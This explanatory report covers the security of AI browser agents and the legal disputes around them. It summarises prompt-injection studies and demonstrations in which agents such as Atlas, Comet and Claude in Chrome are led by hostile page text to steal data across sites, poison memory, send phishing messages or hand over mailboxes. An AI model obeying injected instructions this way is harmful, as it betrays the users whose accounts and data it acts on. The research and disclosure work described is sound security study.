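In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested the latest stable versions of seven products on Macs: Atlas (with and without agent mode), Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI Mode and Brave's Leo assistant.

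To find out what each agent could read, the researchers built web pages about a fictional person called Alice. The main page said that Alice liked cats, a page embedded in it from another website mentioned horses, and a page in a second tab mentioned koalas. They then asked the agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the embedded page.

The researchers counted an ability as present if an agent showed it once, and they repeated failed attempts at least three times in new chats. A "no" in their results is therefore less certain than a "yes". An agent that succeeds 30% of the time would still fail four times in a row in about one of every four such tests.

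| Product | Reads embedded content from another site | Types into a page when the user asks | Reads passwords shown as dots | Theft of one site's data by another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | Preconditions not found |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No | Preconditions not found |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | Preconditions not found |
| Atlas without agent mode | No | Only after switching to agent mode | No | Preconditions not found |
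| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | Preconditions present |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, with auto browse | No | Preconditions present |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Preconditions present |
| Atlas in agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attack succeeded |

The study covers three classes of attack:

- **Data theft.** One website uses the agent to obtain another site's data. This worked on Atlas in both directions. The main page could take data from a page embedded in it, and an embedded page, such as an advertisement, could take data from the page around it.
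- **Action forgery.** One website gets the agent to act on another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner concluded that this was possible in Atlas, Chrome, Claude and Comet if an attacker had a working prompt injection. In their demonstration with Claude, an embedded page got the agent to change the page around it, but only after the user had agreed.
- **Memory poisoning.** A website gives the agent false information that it repeats later. Atlas, Gemini and Comet all drew on earlier chats when the user was in a different tab. Near the end of the experiments, Comet correctly listed seven of Alice's animals from pages the researchers had visited before.

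The University of Washington summarised the result as four browsers that create ways around the same-origin policy. In three of the four, the researchers found such a way but did not manage an attack that used it. They tried only a basic attack, in which they put a harmless request on a test page and told each agent to do what the page asked. Atlas's agent complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. The refusals don't show that those three would withstand a better attack. Atlas's compliance is also weak evidence that it is easily tricked, since the user had told it to obey the page.

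### More power, more exposure

The four agents that could read embedded content from other sites could also act on pages. Firefox's AI Mode, which the university called the least risky of the seven, was also the most limited. It received a page's text only when the user clicked a button to summarise the page.

Chrome is the clearest example of the link because it changed during the study. In the early experiments, Gemini couldn't type into a page. Google released auto browse in late January, which gave Gemini the abilities an attacker needs for action forgery. Edge shows that reading alone is less dangerous. Its assistant, Copilot, was the only one that read tabs from different websites without asking, but it couldn't type or click, so an attacker had no obvious way to get the data out.

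Claude for Chrome had the broadest powers. It was the only agent that could run its own code inside a web page, because Anthropic built it as an extension with permission to access every site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution users against it in particular. An agent's powers determine how much an attacker could do with it, but not whether an attack succeeds. The theft that worked was on Atlas, and Claude refused the basic test even though the researchers had set it to act without asking.

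The good results for Edge and Brave apply to assistants that mostly read. Microsoft already had an agent in limited preview that could act in Edge, and Brave was developing one. If agents that can do more are also more exposed to attack, those agents would probably have scored worse.

The study also gives some independent support for one of OpenAI's limits. Every product could access pages as the signed-in user would see them, but Atlas's agent could do so only after the researchers switched it to logged-in mode. That setting then stayed on, so a user who enabled it for one task would have had to remember to turn it off. The researchers ran their agent-mode tests with logins enabled, so the study doesn't show how much of the theft attack logged-out mode would have prevented.

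### How the vendors replied to the study

The researchers gave all seven vendors more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the paper calls thoughtful responses, and Anthropic and Firefox did not reply. The paper also says Perplexity did not reply, but the university later wrote that Perplexity had declined the report.

OpenAI declined the researchers' submission because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. The objection has some force, since the paper describes the injection used on Atlas as simplified. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner were asking what protects one site from another once an injection works, and they found little such protection in Atlas. That question is hard to dismiss because OpenAI had written weeks earlier that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

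Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the research, and Microsoft's browser was among those that did well. The researchers disclosed the gifts and published their prompts and test pages so others can repeat the work.

The paper recommends that users avoid browser agents for now. Roesner told the university that companies were releasing them "because they're under competitive pressure". This is an informed outsider's opinion about the companies' motives, which the experiments did not test. Since then, OpenAI has closed Atlas, the only product on which the full attack worked, and Anthropic has added the action classifier to Claude in Chrome. The table describes the products as they were in early 2026.

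### Other systematic tests

Neither OpenAI nor Perplexity published an attack success rate for its browser. The closest substitute from outside researchers is the study by Wang and colleagues, which found that browsers with agents frequently violated the same-origin policy, with or without an attacker.

*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025), an earlier automated test, found that all the browsers and assistants it covered blocked simple attacks. By the tenth round of refinement, however, even the best of them failed in 58% to 74% of cases. Those percentages aren't comparable with Anthropic's 11.2% from the same year, because the attacks and counting methods differ. They suggest that a product can block the first version of an attack and fail against the tenth, which is a reason to be cautious about the three refusals in the Washington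 study.

*Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) gives exact version numbers and test dates, and it includes the many measurements that found no vulnerable product. Attack demonstrations almost never include this information. Some vendor teams did not regard the reported problems as a concern, while others assigned them the second-highest priority.

Trail of Bits did not name the products in its January 2026 tests because the vendors had declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a company agree on how and when to publish a flaw. Trail of Bits argues that the weaknesses affect browser agents broadly, but customers can't use the results to compare products.

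### Brave's finding on Comet

Brave reported a flaw in Comet to Perplexity on 25 July 2025, 16 days after the browser's release. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes the flaw, which affected one of Comet's most basic features, summarising a page. When asked for a summary, Comet gave its model part of the page without distinguishing that text from the user's request. An attacker could use this to get into the user's email, according to Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet*.

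Perplexity released an incomplete fix within two days. The problem appeared to be solved by 13 August, and Brave published its findings a week later, according to the timeline in ToolsLib's *AI Security*. Brave then tested Comet again and changed its assessment. JikGuard's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser could expose your data to attackers* quotes Brave's update, which said that Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated the kind of attack described here" and that Brave had reported the problem again.

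A company can block the attack described in a report while a differently worded one still works, because the model tends to follow text on a page. Perplexity's quick patch is therefore compatible with Brave's later complaint that Comet remained vulnerable. But the evidence for that complaint comes only from Brave, and it doesn't show how many variations Brave tried or how many succeeded.

On 21 October 2025, the day OpenAI released Atlas, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) described another attack on Comet and one on Fellou, a smaller agent browser. Brave had reported the Comet flaw to Perplexity on 1 October and the other flaw to Fellou in August. Willison pointed out that it was unclear from Brave's post whether either company had fixed its flaw.

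Brave also believes its work influenced OpenAI. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI implemented several of Brave's security recommendations in Atlas. Brave had advised vendors to ask for confirmation before sensitive actions and to keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing. Atlas asked for confirmations and had a logged-out mode. But OpenAI's Operator was already asking for confirmations in January 2025, months before Brave's report, so OpenAI may have reached some of these decisions on its own.

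### Demonstrations by security companies

In October 2025 LayerX, a browser security company, claimed to have found a way to tamper with the memory in Atlas. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the attack. Outsiders can't tell whether the product had changed since LayerX's test, the setups differed, or the claim was wrong. The claim is weaker evidence than the Washington study's finding on memory, which anyone can check with the published test pages.

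According to Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, LayerX reported in June 2026 that it had gotten six products, including Atlas, Comet and Claude's extension, to leak test credentials. LayerX also said that OpenAI had fixed the problem, Perplexity had closed the report without acting, and Anthropic's patch had failed.

Two months later, the security company Zenity presented attacks that did more visible damage in test accounts. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes the results. Atlas sent phishing messages to a person's WhatsApp contacts. It also arranged an Amazon order for delivery to the attacker, although it was restricted from completing purchases itself. Claude in Chrome gave the attacker a mailbox's contents and access to Google Drive files, and helped the attacker take over Slack and X accounts.

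The takeovers at Slack and X depended on codes sent to the mailbox. A cloud browser signed in to email has the same weakness. Zahn (2026) also warns in *Claude, Gemini, Comet* against relying on permission prompts, because Zenity's attack on Claude succeeded in the mode that asks before acting.

Zenity had reported these problems in December 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report it received. Anthropic classified the ones it received as "informative", a label companies generally use for reports that don't call for a specific fix. SecurityWeek wrote in August that the flaws remained unpatched, but didn't describe a new test against the safeguards Anthropic introduced that month. Zenity's success months earlier therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's 0% for Opus 5.

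Zenity's attacks on Atlas also included an injection that worked from start to finish on a task an ordinary user might request, which OpenAI had found lacking in the Washington report. The two pieces of research make a stronger case together than either does alone, because the Washington study shows that the agent could carry data and actions between sites, and Zenity demonstrated that an attacker could make it do so.

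In the talk *PleaseFix*, Zenity researcher Bargury (2026) links each product's exposure to something its maker chose to allow, such as Comet's access to files or Claude's ability to run scripts on any website. Bargury calls these "design choices, not vulnerabilities". If vendors agree, that would help explain why some declined reports or left them without a fix, because removing the weakness would mean removing something the agent is supposed to do. This fits the view that vendors knowingly valued access above isolation, although the label on a bug report is weak evidence of what a company's leaders thought.

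In September 2026, researchers at Forever Security published BragJack, which showed that a malicious extension already installed in a browser could hijack Claude in Chrome and the AI assistants in Chrome, Comet, Edge and Opera Neon. The Hacker News reported in *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) that Google and Microsoft had fixed their versions of the flaw.

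### Operator was attackable too

Nearly all of these tests target agents on the user's own computer. Roesner and Kohlbrenner chose products that people use alongside ordinary browsing, and left out tools such as Google's Project Mariner that mainly automate a browser. They say those tools have many of the same weaknesses because they also act with the user's authority. The scarcity of published attacks on cloud browsers therefore reflects what researchers chose to test and is not evidence of safety.

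The main exception is Johann Rehberger's work in early 2025, which got Operator to leak a private email address from a signed-in account. That is a small loss compared with a mailbox, but Rehberger obtained the address within weeks of Operator's release, even though OpenAI had trained the model to resist such attacks and added a monitor to catch them.

The attack gave no access to the logins on the user's own computer. OpenAI's next agent, released that July, still kept sessions after a task ended, so the company evidently didn't see the leak as a reason to stop storing logins.

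This one case shows that a cloud browser with logins was vulnerable to prompt injection, so it matters more than another attack on Comet would in explaining why vendors moved to users' own browsers. It doesn't show whether attacks succeeded more often on Operator or on Atlas, and no outside study has compared a vendor's cloud browser with its local one.

### What the testers had to gain

Many of the researchers had a commercial interest in the results. Brave was building its own browser agent when it examined Comet, and Thurrott reports that this was why it began looking at competitors. LayerX sells browser security, and Zenity sells security for AI agents. Forever Security said it had earned about $20,000 in bug bounties (rewards companies pay for reported flaws) across the five products in BragJack.

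These interests mainly affect which results become public and how researchers present them; they don't make the findings false. A bounty even counts slightly in a finding's favour, because a vendor seldom pays for a report it considers worthless. But a company that sells protection gains from a frightening demonstration, not from announcing that a competitor's browser resisted every attack. Brave would tell its readers about weaknesses in Comet, but probably not about those in its own assistant.

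Vendors have an incentive to play down attacks when they call one unrealistic or a report merely informative. Findings deserve the most confidence when the vendor has accepted them or others can repeat them. Microsoft accepted the BragJack flaw in Edge and fixed it, and others can repeat the Washington researchers' published tests. LayerX's claim about Atlas's memory meets neither condition.

### Evidence of harm to real users

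None of these tests and reports documents a real user losing money or data because an attacker took over a browser agent. The Washington researchers used their own accounts and test pages, LayerX used a harmless file, and The Hacker News says the BragJack findings were demonstrations, not attacks seen in the wild.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) cites two reports of prompt injections found on live websites, one from the security company Palo Alto Networks in March 2026 and one from Google in April. These findings show that people have at least experimented with planting hostile text on the public web. To establish harm, an investigator would also have to show that an agent read the text, obeyed it and damaged someone's account.

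Public counts of AI incidents can include researchers' demonstrations, so not every entry should be read as a case with victims. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, says that the flaws Zenity presented caused "significant harm to users' privacy and property". An AI system wrote that summary, and the event it describes was a demonstration at a conference.

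Criminals have harmed people through browser extensions. Underhill (2026), in *260K Users Exposed in AI Extension Scam*, reported that more than 260,000 Chrome users had installed fake AI assistants that gave remote servers access to their browser activity. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (September 2026) described thefts through another group of extensions. Both reports make BragJack's starting condition, a malicious extension already in the browser, more plausible, but neither involves a hijacked agent. An attacker with such an extension can often steal from people without using the agent.

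The lack of confirmed victims is some evidence that attacks on browser agents have been rare so far, but it is hard to tell how strong that evidence is. Websites process a hijacked agent's request as if it came from the account's owner, so a victim may notice an unfamiliar order or a missing file and never connect it with a page the agent read days earlier. The vendors are better placed to find these cases because they can compare complaints with records of what their agents did. None of the vendor test results described earlier includes a count of attacks on customers.

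## Objections from websites, courts and employers

When an agent uses an existing login, the user has agreed to it and the vendor has planned for it, but the website usually has no say. On 4 November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity for letting Comet's agent act in customers' Amazon accounts. Over the next ten months it won an order against Perplexity that never took effect, lost on appeal and filed a new complaint on different legal grounds.

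### What Amazon objected to

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity began before Comet. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written for Amazon four days before the lawsuit, gives Amazon's account. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing orders for customers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. It agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had settled on terms. By early August 2025, Amazon had noticed Comet's agent in its store. Perplexity refused to make the agent identify itself, so Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, according to Kaba, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the block.

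Amazon's demand letter is one side's account, but Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary of the later appeal, also reports the refusal. It says Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. A user-agent string is a line of text that a browser sends to a website to identify its software.

Amazon claimed three kinds of harm. It said it had spent money tracking Comet and building defences, and had to spend more when Perplexity evaded them. It argued that the agent endangered customers' data, citing flaws that outside researchers had found. It also complained that Comet made shopping worse, because the agent might not choose the best price and didn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery.

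Perplexity replied in a public post that Amazon was "blocking user choice with litigious bullying" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025). It also argued, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), that Amazon wanted to suppress a product that undermined its advertising and upselling. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, similarly argues that an agent can ignore the sponsored products in Amazon's search results, and that people who send Comet to Amazon presumably prefer this.

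That is a good answer to the complaint about shopping, but it doesn't address the first complaint, because neither Perplexity nor Comet's users paid for Amazon's investigation. Kaba gives no figure for the cost, which Amazon can easily afford. A small shop would have more trouble detecting such an agent, and even more trouble suing its maker.

### Whose permission counts

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and its counterpart in California. To win under the CFAA, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out, a company has to show that the defendant:

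1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. did so without authorisation, or went beyond it,
3. thereby obtained information,
4. from a computer that the law protects, and
5. caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

Comet's users had let the agent into their accounts, but Amazon had told Perplexity to keep it out. The second element therefore raised the question of whether a customer's permission is enough when the website has refused.

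On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in northern California decided that a user's permission probably wasn't enough to authorize Perplexity's access to Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted by Search Engine Journal. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 ruling against a company that kept accessing Facebook after Facebook blocked it and told it to stop. According to Jones Day, no court had applied that reasoning to AI agents before.

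Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. It barred Perplexity from using any AI agent in the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet. But the courts put the order on hold during the appeal, so it never took effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the injunction on 4 August 2026. It concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. That settled the first element of the claim, so the court didn't decide whether a customer's permission was enough.

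The court reached this conclusion by tracing the path of the data. Comet's agent takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's browser then makes the request to Amazon. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others, stressed that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly and never receive the user's password. The agent couldn't be the intruder either, because the law applies to persons and the court considered the agent a tool.

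The judges also worried that Amazon's broad reading of the CFAA, which is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, could make people criminals for using an AI browser. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that they kept the ruling narrow. It covers the two anti-hacking laws and the facts about Comet then before the court, and it leaves other claims open.

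The court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing. The judges were deciding whether Amazon had shown enough harm to itself to justify an order before trial, not how well the agent resisted attacks, so the ruling doesn't establish that Comet was safe. Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

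### A legal advantage for the user's machine

The ruling gives vendors a reason to run agents on users' computers. Cooley warns that an agent carries more legal risk if the vendor's own servers contact websites, and Ropes & Gray advises developers to consider this when they design their products.

The advantage, though, comes from sending requests from the user's computer, not from using existing logins. A separate profile on that computer does the same, so a vendor could probably benefit from the ruling without touching the user's everyday sessions. The ruling also can't explain why vendors moved to users' browsers in 2025, because it came a year later. It evidently didn't deter OpenAI from using remote browsers, since the company added sign-in to its cloud browser three weeks after the ruling.

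It is also hard to judge who is responsible by whose computer sends the request. Amazon's lawyer told the appeals court that the agent would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity, so the user couldn't be acting alone. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer. The agent would then work without the connection, but Amazon would probably object just as much.

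The same post also describes the opposite problem, in which a vendor could send its own commands through a user's browser without the user asking, and the traffic would still come from the user's computer. At the hearing in June 2026, Judge Eric Tung suggested another way to see Comet, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

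Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's post on his blog, expects courts to look more closely at what vendors do to help their users. In comments added to the post, he warns that a vendor could cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the legally responsible party. More autonomous agents seem likely to test where that line is, because an agent that starts work without being asked is harder to describe as the user's tool.

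### Should an agent identify itself?

Amazon has said publicly that an outside service should operate openly and accept a business's decision not to take part. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which work with the restaurants whose meals they sell. Openness could also help security, because a shop that knew an agent had placed an order could ask the customer to confirm an unusual delivery address.

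Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon's terms required agents to identify themselves and also restricted them to the public parts of the site. Under both rules, Comet's agent could have searched for products but not used a customer's account. Perplexity therefore had good reason to think that identifying the agent would get it shut out.

Defenders of the open web reply that a browser works for its user, and that websites have no right to choose the user's software. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. Educated Guesswork answers that browsers have imitated each other for years, because websites often withhold features from browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's own user-agent string includes the names of Mozilla and Safari, and the smaller browsers Vivaldi and Brave often use Chrome's string. The post argues that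 if a website's terms can exclude an agent, they could also exclude a browser that blocks advertisements.

The comparison with ad blockers works well against the idea that a shop may control how customers see its pages, but less well against the security argument. Someone using the Vivaldi browser still chooses what to buy, whereas an agent may obey a malicious instruction in a product review. EFF's point that most of Amazon's pages are public helps Perplexity only partly, because the injunction concerned password-protected pages.

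OpenAI's cloud browser avoids much of this dispute because it signs its requests, and OpenAI accepts that each website decides whether to let the browser in. A website can identify the software from the signature and the customer from the session cookie, so it could let the agent look up an order but require the customer to approve a payment personally.

| | Cloud browser that signs its requests | Agent in the user's own browser |
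|---|---|---|
| Where requests come from | The vendor's machines | The customer's computer |
| What the website can see | That an agent is using the customer's session | Often only what looks like the customer's browser |
| How the website can refuse | A rule for that agent | Detection, which the vendor may evade, or its terms of service |
| Who "accesses" the site under the CFAA | Not settled by the August ruling | Probably the user, if the agent works like Comet |

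A local agent could identify itself too. Perplexity could have changed Comet's user-agent string, although any program can copy one. A signature is harder to fake. It is also harder to provide from a user's computer, because the vendor would have to either protect the signing key on machines it doesn't control or sign each request on its own servers.

### Amazon turns to contract law

A website that loses under an anti-hacking law can still rely on its terms of service. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit wrote that Amazon could still regulate its users this way. Ropes & Gray points to an earlier case in which such terms changed the outcome. The data company hiQ had won a Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting public data from LinkedIn wasn't hacking, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction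 against hiQ.

On 21 September 2026 Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that its own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns which computers contact Amazon, it bears on the fact that decided the appeal.

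Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the evening before. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them, but that doesn't address an objection to storing them at all. In its statement about Muse, Amazon repeated almost word for word what it had said about Comet ten months earlier.

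The notice shows that contract law applies most easily to Amazon's customers, who accepted its conditions. It may be harder to show that a vendor did. Goldman asks whether Amazon could pursue users, and sees problems either way. If websites can enforce any restriction they write, people may take on serious legal risks without knowing it, because hardly anyone reads the terms before visiting a site. If they can't enforce such restrictions, a website that has clearly refused an agent has little legal help in keeping it out. For now, a customer who lets an agent use an existing login may be breaking an agreement without realising it, even after approving the vendor's permission prompt.

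### Employers and their employees' logins

An employer's position resembles Amazon's in that an employee can give an agent access to a company system, but the company owns the system and its data. Even without an attacker, an agent designed like Comet could expose that data. If an employee used it on a page of customer records, it would send screenshots to the vendor's servers, possibly without the company or its customers knowing.

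In December 2025 the research firm Gartner recommended that companies block AI browsers. A complete block is simple to explain to staff, and it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a hostile page. But it also prevents staff from using agents to work in internal dashboards, a use Anthropic promotes.

Vendors now offer employers narrower controls. Employers can limit Anthropic's Chrome agent to a list of approved sites, and administrators can turn browsing on or off in Copilot Cowork. Workspace permissions can also control access to OpenAI's cloud browser. An approved list suits a company that wants an agent to update its expense system and visit no other site, but it does less to protect webmail.

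These settings apply to subscriptions the employer manages. An employee with a personal subscription could install a different agent, so the company would also have to control which browsers and extensions people can add to their work computers. Even then, an employee could sign in to a work site through a personal account's cloud browser. If the company runs that site itself, it could refuse requests signed as coming from ChatGPT.

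An employer also can't give an agent permission on behalf of other websites. A company may put a supplier's portal on its approved list even though the supplier's terms forbid agents. The employee, the employer and the agent's vendor would then have agreed to the access without the supplier's consent.
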